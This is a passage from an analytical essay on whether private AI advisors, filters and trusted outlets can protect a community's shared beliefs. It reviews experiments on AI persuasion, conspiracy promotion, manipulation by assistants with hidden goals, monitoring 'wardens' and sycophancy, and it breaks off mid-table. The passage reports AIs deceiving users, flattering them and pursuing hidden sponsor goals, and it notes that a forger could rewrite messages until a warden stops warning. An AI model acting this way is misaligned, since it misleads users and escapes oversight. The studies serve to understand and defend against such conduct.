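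Results from West Africa suggest that the effect of political information depends on how many people receive it. In Mali, Gottlieb (2012) told voters in some of 95 localities what their government could be doing for them (*Does Raising Voter Expectations Improve Accountability?*). In survey experiments with 5,560 people, those in informed villages were more willing to vote against poor performers, and the effect was larger when most villages in the area had received the information. The experiments measured stated intentions, not votes. In Benin, Adida, Gottlieb and Kramon gave voters information about their legislators' performance (*Breaking the Clientelistic Voting Equilibrium*). Voters rewarded good performance only if the information reached much of the district and came with a message about why performance mattered. Otherwise, good news lost the incumbent votes.

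A household in one of the poorly covered districts of Benin could have known everything about its legislator without changing the outcome. But announcing a message does not guarantee that it becomes common knowledge, as the Mexican loudspeaker case shows.

### Answers written for one reader

Readers of a newspaper's front page learn the news and also roughly what their neighbours have read. An AI answer written for one person doesn't show them what others have read. From such answers, a parent might learn about arsenic in the school's taps, and a retired neighbour about the likely water bill. Even if both answers are accurate, neither person learns what the other knows.

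Sarkar (2026), in *Filter Babel*, imagines an extreme case of this. Maya gets news, novels and films that AI has generated for her alone, and AI agents rewrite all her messages to suit each reader. At lunch, a colleague mentions a documentary about Everest. Maya has seen one too, but she can't tell whether it was the same film and doesn't ask. Sarkar worries that people in this position will associate the same words with different experiences. Because AI translators would keep their conversations running smoothly, the speakers might not notice how little they understood each other.

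Sarkar doesn't claim that this is happening, and the paper has no data. Sarkar also makes a case for personalisation. An AI tutor that showed each user conflicting evidence, chosen to address that user's blind spots, might teach people to judge sources better than broadcasting did. People also need some private experience to have anything of their own to contribute to a discussion.

One of its proposals is a "shared-seed" mode, in which AI systems would generate some of their output from a public starting point so that many users saw the same thing. Platforms could also measure how much each person's information overlaps with other people's. Sarkar concedes that people who see the same thing can interpret it differently. Researchers could test the main hypothesis by pairing people who have spent a long time with different personalised media and letting AI translate between them. They would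 then check whether both people draw the same conclusions from a conversation that both think went well.

In the town, the problem is smaller and probably easier to fix. An advisor could give everyone the laboratory's finding in the same words, with a link to one public page and the number of households that have read it, and put any tailored explanation underneath. Community Notes on X already work partly this way, because everyone who opens a post can see the correction attached to it. But the count is useful only if other households' advisors report to it honestly, so no household can get this feature on its own.

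### Decisions that need nobody else

Accurate private beliefs are enough when the people who hold them also make the decision and bear its consequences. A brewery or household that tests its own water can install a filter without persuading anyone else.

An investor who correctly expects a company to pay its debts can buy its bonds and collect the money when they fall due, even if everyone else still doubts the company. An investor who has to sell next month can't count on being right to make a profit, because the price will depend on what other people believe by then. Markets also let a well-informed minority back its judgement with as much money as it can raise, whereas in an election each voter gets only one vote.

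Small groups can manage both halves of the problem. If five board members are each right 95 percent of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 99.9 percent of the time. If they all rely on the same advisor, it is right only 95 percent of the time. They can also make a fact common knowledge by reading it aloud at the start of a meeting. A few dozen households on one street could do the same and then share the cost of a small treatment unit. The unit would treat the water in their homes, but the school's water would still depend on the town's vote.

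## Experiments on how AI persuades, with truth and with falsehood

Before the town votes, both sides may send AI to talk to undecided neighbours. If AI moved people towards the truth more easily than away from it, the side that agrees with the laboratory report would have the advantage Finnveden hoped for, even if both sides had equally good AI.

In encouraging early experiments, published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Participants' belief fell and was still lower two months later, although according to theories of politically motivated reasoning, facts were unlikely to change such beliefs. But the chatbot argued only the sceptical side, so the experiments couldn't show whether arguing for the truth had made it more persuasive.

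### How far a conversation moves people

Studies of political persuasion followed in December 2025. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, reports on 76,977 British adults who each talked with one of 19 models, including some of the most advanced available in May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. An older version of GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by about 9 points in conversation. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

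Hause Lin and colleagues reported similar experiments in *Nature*, with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland before national elections. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* puts the American sample at roughly 2,300 people. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* describes similar effects in the other two countries, and only slight ones on people who already supported the chatbot's candidate. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later.

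### Facts do most of the work

The *Science* experiments also varied the models and their instructions, to find out what makes an AI persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o, which differed in its later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 drafts (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
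| Giving the AI personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

Choosing among drafts is the attack Christiano described in his exchange with Wei Dai. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each draft reply would change the listener's mind, then sent the highest-scoring one. This made a small open model, the kind that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points to leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts differ less. Skilled persuasion therefore costs little, which helps the forgers but also a neighbourhood group with no money for a campaign.

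Personal information mattered much less than worries about "microtargeting" suggest. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The number of factual claims did matter. The instruction to use facts was more persuasive than seven other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. When Lin's team told a chatbot to make no factual claims, it became much less persuasive, according to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*.

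### More claims, and more false ones

In the *Science* experiments, an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81 percent of the AIs' 466,769 claims as accurate. But the most persuasive settings were the least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that an AI with every setting tuned for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

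The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims, not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand, who worked on both papers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies aren't more compelling than truth. A model that runs out of good evidence but has to keep making claims will presumably use worse ones, so it would make more errors when good evidence for its side is scarcer, either in general or in its training data. In Lin's experiments, the AIs that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stay truthful. In a commentary that Nature Asia (2025) quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in what the models "know".

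*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The AI beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds in a typical 14-minute chat. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Across the 13 groups in the main comparison, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for only 75 percent. Participants didn't seem to notice false claims, as their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

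Comparing 13 group averages can't prove that the claims did the persuading, but the results from the limited AI also suggest that they did. Private advisors could be useful here, since software can check 37 claims in 14 minutes and a person can't.

### The same AI on both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, made a comparison that was missing in 2024, between AI arguing for conspiracy theories and AI arguing against them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories as false, so an AI arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

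| Model | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o with orders to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

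On average, a model that was free to lie was little or no more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. But the largest changes of mind were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Participants still rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed.

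Another model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. It usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Developers can evidently build models that favour the truth, which benefits everyone who talks to those models, but someone who wanted to deceive people would use a different one.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that being right can make an AI more persuasive when people start out very confident. They gave people questions about science, logic and probability, then had an AI argue for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants were unsure, it persuaded them of wrong answers at least as often as right ones. When they had been very confident about the first question they discussed, it persuaded them 84 percent of the time if it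 was right and 57 percent if it was wrong. In another of the experiments, being right gave the AI no such advantage when it stated its answer without arguing for it. So people who know something about a subject can apparently test an argument against what they know. If good private advice leads people to learn less, as in the model by Acemoglu and his co-authors, it may also make them easier to mislead.

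Even so, AI is much better than people at defending a false answer. GPT-5 persuaded new participants, who had again been confident of their answers, to accept false answers 63 percent of the time. Human persuaders succeeded 33 percent of the time with false answers and 65 percent with true ones.

Experience protected people only if they learned the correct answers. After four conversations, Jones and colleagues had the AI argue against a correct answer that each participant felt sure of. Among those who had seen the correct answer after every conversation, 67 percent gave in if the AI had always been right before, and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Among those who hadn't, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A household soon learns whether its advisor was right about tomorrow's weather, but it may wait years to learn whether the advice about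 arsenic was right.

### What people pass on

What people tell others also affects the shared environment. In the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of participants who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by about 9 points with each, and neither rise was clearly distinguishable from chance.

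People may be more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Although nobody actually posted anything, this is the most encouraging result in these experiments for those who hope public discussion will correct itself. It is less reassuring for secret ballots, because people can still vote based on false beliefs they keep private.

### Misleading people with true statements

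In one experiment in the table, researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and hardly affected how well it debunked them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the AI began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. But when the AI was told to promote a theory, belief in it still rose by 4.6 points on average. An AI can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

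"Bayesian persuasion", an economic theory that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, describes how far this can go. In it, a sender decides what information a perfectly rational receiver will get. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 30 percent chance the well is safe, and will vote against the treatment plant only if that chance reaches 50 percent. If the plant's opponents pay for a perfect test and publish the result, they win the neighbour's vote 30 percent of the time.

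They can do better with a poor test, one that always passes a safe well but also passes a contaminated one three times in seven. The well then passes with probability

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6,$$

and half of those passes are correct, so a pass raises the neighbour's estimate to exactly 50 percent. The opponents now win the vote 60 percent of the time, although they publish every result and the neighbour knows how poor the test is. Without any test, the neighbour would always vote for the plant and be wrong 30 percent of the time. With this test, the neighbour is still wrong 30 percent of the time.

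Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to measure how well models persuade by choosing what to reveal and when. They took topics from human debates and had one model try to change another's stance. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 were more persuasive, and training by trial and error made a small model about as persuasive as large ones. The listener was always an AI, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well this works on people. The 45 human participants only judged whether the listener's changes of mind looked reasonable.

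An advisor that checks claims one by one would find nothing wrong with the published test result. To protect its user, it would have to look into why nobody had paid for a better test, and perhaps find someone to pay for one.

### A persuader against a defender

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested whether one AI can protect people from manipulation by another. Their 120 participants made decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, with help from an AI assistant that sometimes had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. The assistant achieved its hidden goal 65 percent of the time, but only 30 percent of the time with participants who also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private warnings. The warden was a weaker model than the assistant, which supports Christiano's view that spotting manipulation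 takes no more skill than producing it. The result is also good evidence that private protection helps.

The warden also made people warier of honest assistants, whose users made the right decision 8.6 points less often. In the hiring task, it tended to mistake ordinary comparisons of the candidates for steering, and its benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. The persuader never saw the warnings, which made the warden's task easier. A forger with access to the same warden could rewrite a message until it triggered no warning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also raises the risk that its warning system will make users feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulator when they should leave.

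An AI can also repair the damage afterwards. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a second conversation corrected the false claims and lowered belief by 19 points, to 6 points below where it had started. But the researchers also told participants that the first AI had misled them. In the town, the household and the forgers can each accuse the other's AI of misleading people. Such accusations can make even an honest AI less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus of academic economists, with instructions not to deceive, and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

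Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, suggest that AI content from two sides might cancel out. None of these experiments tests this, because no participant heard two AIs argue opposite sides at once. If true and false arguments are about equally persuasive, cancelling out would leave people with roughly the views they started with. That would be fine in a well-informed town, but in a town where most voters already lean the wrong way, they would still make the wrong decision.

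### Whether people would listen

Much of the scepticism about these results comes from the researchers themselves. Their participants had signed up and were paid, whereas few people would otherwise choose to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger's chatbot. In Lin's experiments, participants even knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more than skill, and the forgers' main difficulty may be getting people to talk to their AI.

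This is a strong objection to predictions of mass persuasion by unsolicited chatbots, but it is incomplete, because participants in the *Science* experiments could collect their pay after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average. The objection is also weaker for assistants that people already consult. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and whoever controls one of these assistants doesn't need to find an audience. Experience with AI may protect people a little. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, although people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade.

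The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity, and professional fundraisers persuaded them to give 7 pence more, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

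The fading of persuasive effects helps less when people will decide soon. The town votes in a month, when more than a third of the effect might remain, and a campaign could wait until the last week to hold its conversations. It could also talk to the same people repeatedly, but nobody knows whether the effects add up. In a quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the AI became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while human persuaders did not.

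## Experiments on personal filters, AI advisors and trusted outlets

Most participants in the persuasion experiments faced the AI alone. A household worried about the forgers could get help from software that detects fakes, a filter for its feeds, an AI advisor that checks claims, or a newspaper it trusts. Researchers have tested all four with real users, and some work much better than others.

### Detecting synthetic content

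The household might start by asking whether the video of the waterworks manager is genuine, but it shouldn't rely on its own eyes to decide. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people shown a set of difficult images told real from synthetic 54 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 viewers judged 60 percent of videos correctly, but only 43 percent of those that AI had made from a written description. In *DF26* (2026), participants labelled as fake 25.2 percent of the videos from the hardest generator and 24.0 percent of the genuine ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

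Automated detectors do well on familiar test collections and much worse on what circulates online. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) recounts that no commercial detector reached 90 percent accuracy on a collection of fakes that people shared on social media in 2024. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a harsher test of seven video detectors, set to raise a false alarm on 5 percent of real videos. The detectors caught an average of 2.8 to 7.5 percent of the fakes, depending on the generator. Suppose that half of all videos like the manager's are fake. In the best case, an alarm would raise the chance that this one is fake from 50 to 60 percent. In the worst case, it would lower the chance to 36 percent, because the detectors flagged a larger share of real videos than of fake ones.

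The results are poor partly because platforms compress a video each time someone reposts it, which removes the faint traces many detectors look for. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) simulated this with 10,000 videos and found that most detectors built on general-purpose AI models classify nearly every video as real.

Text is a partial exception. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had five such people judge 300 articles, and their majority vote misclassified only one. Pooling clues may also help people identify AI-generated pictures, at least for now, according to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), which studies a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious images together. But the household mainly wants to know whether a document is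 true, and even a perfect detector of AI writing would miss a forgery written by a person.

Training helps if it teaches people what to look for. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that short lessons improved their ability to recognise fake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real ones. Warnings without such guidance can do harm. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed 897 Canadians videos that explained what AI tools can produce but gave no tips for spotting it. Viewers then judged more of the news to be false but were no better at telling false news from true.

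### Filters for social media feeds

A filter can also sort posts by their content rather than by who or what made them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment with a browser extension that reorders a user's feed on X without the platform's help. The extension sends each batch of posts to a language model, which checks the political ones for eight kinds of hostile or anti-democratic content, such as support for partisan violence. It then moves posts with at least four of these to the bottom.

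The trial lasted ten days in the summer of 2024 and involved 1,256 Americans. The filter cut exposure to such posts by 91 percent. Compared with a control group, its users' feelings towards the opposing party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. In a parallel experiment, adding more of these posts cooled feelings by 2.5 degrees. About three quarters of participants didn't notice any effect on their experience of X.

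*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer trial. For six months around the 2024 American election, 9,386 people used an extension that either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds alone or applied one of five new rankings. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other by about 1.5 degrees. One ranking added posts from 95 credible news sources, so that news made up as much as 15 percent of the feed. People who got this ranking scored no higher on a test of news knowledge and reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

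These trials are good evidence that a private filter can change how people feel about their neighbours, but weak evidence that it leaves them better informed. The second trial may understate the effect of filtering because the extension didn't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if platforms changed the ranking for everyone, because politicians and others who post would then adapt to it, which a household can't bring about with its own extension.

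### Email spam

Email has the longest record of private filtering. In 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at the Digital Equipment Corporation, sent an advertisement to about 400 people on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. By the mid-2000s most email was spam, and many people expected spam to make email useless.

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described a spam filter that learned from its user's own mail. It counted how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate messages, then combined the evidence with Bayes' rule. If a word is 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, finding it in a message multiplies the odds that the message is spam by 20. Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and lost no legitimate ones. Spammers responded with misspellings and pictures of text, but the filters adapted, and few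 people now think much about spam.

But the filters didn't eliminate spam. Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that it still cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Each dollar of revenue came with about $100 of harm to others. Rao and Reiley say the harm would have been much greater if firms hadn't invested in filters. Spam survived because sending it costs almost nothing. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and found that nearly 350 million messages produced 28 sales. In the Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model, when lies cost this little to produce relative to truth, lying stays profitable until close to 100 percent of readers can screen.

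Spam filtering is also less of a private good than it looks. Large email providers learn from millions of users who click "report spam", so each household's reports protect strangers. Since 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to prove which domain their mail comes from, a rule no single user could have imposed. Spam was also vulnerable at the payment stage. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko et al., 2011) found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95 percent of the drugs, software and imitation luxury goods that spam advertised.

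The comparison is encouraging for a household that wants to keep forged documents out of its inbox. But false claims are harder to filter than spam, because users recognise most spam and can correct the filter, whereas someone who believes a forgery won't report it. False claims about the well can also affect people who never read them, because their neighbours' beliefs decide the vote, whereas advertisements for fake watches rarely affect anyone except their readers.

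### Advisors that check facts

An AI advisor can explain why a claim is false or confirm that it is true. In an early experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw verdicts from ChatGPT, which then ran on the now long-outdated GPT-3.5.

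| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The AI recognised nearly all the false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts became no better at telling true from false. Belief in the true headlines it had called false fell by about 13 percentage points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and in false headlines by 18 points, mostly because readers believed more of the true ones.

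Newer systems that search the web before they answer do better. *@Grok Is This True?* examined 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users sent to the AI systems Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, verdicts from these systems made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their response depended on their political party.

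*Fact-check?* (2026) gives later figures from the same research, for 188 posts that three professional fact-checkers had rated. Grok agreed with a professional 57.9 percent of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. By this measure, Grok was roughly as good as one more fact-checker. The professionals' frequent disagreement suggests that many of these posts had no clear answer.

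People who consult an AI that is always right still make mistakes. In an experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the AI always gave the right answer about a claim, but its users' accuracy rose only from 63 to 80 percent. The household with the perfect advisor from the first section would have to follow it more closely than these participants did to be right every time. But following an advisor closely is dangerous if it is sometimes wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that some forms of AI help were the most useful when the AI was right and the most harmful when it was wrong, with no overall gain. Help that left people to rely more on search results and evidence raised accuracy from 71 to 79 percent where the AI's own verdict was right, and did no detectable harm where it was wrong.

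An advisor's help may also end when the conversation does. In *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), 961 people either checked claims with one of two kinds of AI help, searched for themselves, or read unrelated news. The two groups with AI help made the largest immediate gains. Ten days later, on new claims and without the AI, they did no better than the people who had read unrelated news, while those who had searched for themselves kept a large advantage. However, the researchers added the self-search group in a later phase, so it may have differed from the others in more than its method.

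Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. Their accuracy in spotting fake news rose by 21 percent during sessions with an AI, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15 percent. The study was small, and because every participant used the AI, boredom or harder questions might explain some of the decline. The loss may not matter much to a household that always has its advisor at hand, but it matters more to the neighbours if the household no longer notices errors in what they tell it.

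Forecasting contests offer one measure of how accurate AI judgement can be. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In a separate comparison, professional forecasters led the best bots by 20 points per question in spring 2025. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. An advisor with expert-level judgement is therefore no longer hypothetical, although AI has done less well in audits of the news answers that ordinary users get. Forecasts can also be checked, because everyone eventually learns the answer.

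### A trusted newspaper

A household could instead pay a news outlet to do the checking. *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, let Campante and colleagues test whether worry about AI fakes makes readers value such an outlet more. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took a short quiz. A random half tried to identify the AI-generated image in each of three pairs of pictures. The others looked at similar pairs and said which countries the pictures were taken in.

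Readers who took the AI quiz chose among four answers and got 28 percent right, little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Afterwards their concern about misinformation was about 0.3 standard deviations higher than in the other group. Their trust in news fell, including their trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The fall was 0.1 standard deviations according to the abstract of the 2025 working paper, and 0.05 according to slides by Campante and colleagues from July 2026.

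Yet readers who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5 percent more daily visits to the newspaper's pages over the next three days, an effect that faded within a few weeks. After five months, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher than in the other group. Only about 4 percent of the other group had cancelled by then, and the three-question quiz cut cancellations by about a third. The extra subscriptions are worth €456,000 a year, according to the slides.

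Campante and colleagues' explanation is that readers compare sources. AI makes every source less reliable, but a newspaper whose reporters can check a picture loses less reliability than a stranger's social media account. Readers can therefore trust the newspaper a little less and still have more reason to turn to it. In the town, a newspaper that sent someone to the laboratory could gain subscribers because of the forgery.

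This is some of the best evidence for private protection, because it records what people did over several months. But most of the participants were already well protected. About 94 percent were subscribers, and the participants' average trust rating for the newspaper was 2.9 out of 3. The extra visits came from heavy readers, with no detectable increase among light ones. The quiz didn't change how much people said they would pay for a subscription, and a further survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust.

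A larger trial followed in September 2025. Its public registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), describes about 150,000 subscribers in three equal groups. One group received an email with an article and quiz about spotting fake videos, another received an email with a different article, and the third received no email. The team's slides from July 2026 don't include results for this trial. The results should help separate the effect of worrying about AI from the effect of hearing from the newspaper.

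Suspicion can also hurt an honest outlet. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a closely matched AI image. Without labels, 47 percent of those shown the photograph thought it was AI-generated, as did 46 percent of those shown the AI image. People who thought they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the image was a real photograph. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so the people who held them may have already disliked the outlet. Printing the photographer's credit under the real photograph only reduced the share who thought it was AI-generated from 47 to 43 percent, so a newspaper may find it hard to convince readers that its photographs are real.

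### Who adopts these tools, and who pays

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) proposes "angels-on-the-shoulder", AI tools that combine several of these devices to help people make decisions they would still endorse later.

- A recommender picks what to read according to what its user was glad to have read a few days later.
- A tutor plans lessons around gaps in the user's knowledge.
- A briefing tool gathers the main considerations before a decision.
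- A coach asks questions that help the user reflect.
- A "guardian angel" runs in the background and speaks up when the user is about to do something they may regret.

All of this looks technically feasible, and ordinary chatbots already do parts of it. Forethought is more worried about adoption. Many people won't look for such tools, and those with the most fixed beliefs, who may benefit most from a coach, may also be among the least likely to want one. Platforms funded by advertising may also resist add-ons that divert their users' attention.

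The trials partly support these worries. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension for the trial by Stray and colleagues, only 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey. Overconfidence may be another obstacle. A 2026 survey in heise online's *AI fraud* found that almost half of German internet users say they can recognise AI-generated content, but very few look closely. General-purpose AI advisors spread much more easily, presumably because people want them for other reasons. Churina and colleagues note that half of American adults now use a chatbot.

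Price is a smaller obstacle than it used to be, but it still matters. Forethought expects that an always-on angel could be expensive to run at first, and the recommender it proposes would pay for articles on the user's behalf. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2025) found that only 18 percent of people across 20 richer countries paid for online news. If good protection costs money or takes effort, it will go first to people who already read a lot of news, like the heavy readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but their less protected neighbours will have an equal vote on the treatment plant.

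Advertisers could cover the cost for everyone else, as they do for much of the web. This would narrow the gap in access, but it would give the advisor's maker a second customer whose interests may differ from the user's.

### Whether users can check an advisor's loyalty

Forethought calls tools that manipulate or constrain their users "fallen angels". An AI advisor can become one even without a hidden sponsor, by flattering its user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them.

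Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, talking to a flattering AI made participants more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again.

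Users can catch crude flattery, but subtler flattery is harder to notice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release, after users complained that it praised almost anything. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Participants preferred the chatbots that agreed with them, and talking to these chatbots left them with more extreme and more certain views. They saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased. A household that judged its AI advisor's loyalty by how fair it seemed would therefore be inclined to dismiss an honest advisor that challenged its views.

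Asking a second advisor is a better test. A "warden" AI like the one in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment can catch a good deal of manipulation. Comparing two advisors' answers can also expose a problem, though it doesn't show which advisor is at fault. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that when Grok and Perplexity rated the same posts, they agreed 53 percent of the time, and in 14 percent of cases one rated a claim true and the other false.

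The household could also test its advisor on questions it can answer for itself. This works for general accuracy, but it easily misses rare, deliberate disloyalty. Suppose an advisor slants one answer in a thousand to suit a sponsor. A household that checks 300 random answers has a 26 percent chance of finding a slanted one. Ten households that each check 300 and pool their results have a 95 percent chance. Someone could sell such findings to subscribers, much as consumer magazines sell product tests, but news that an advisor had cheated its users would soon reach people who hadn't paid.

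## How much synthetic content reaches people and what it does to trust

A household's need for filters and advisors depends partly on how much synthetic content reaches it. The best-known figures measure how much content AI produces, but people see or hear only a small part of it.

### AI-written text on the web

Four studies have estimated AI's share of web text with detectors, programs that look for statistical patterns typical of AI writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) and *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026) sampled whatever was online at the time. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam et al., 2026) and Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* looked at newly published material. All except Graphite's also counted text that AI had only helped to write or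 edit.

| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
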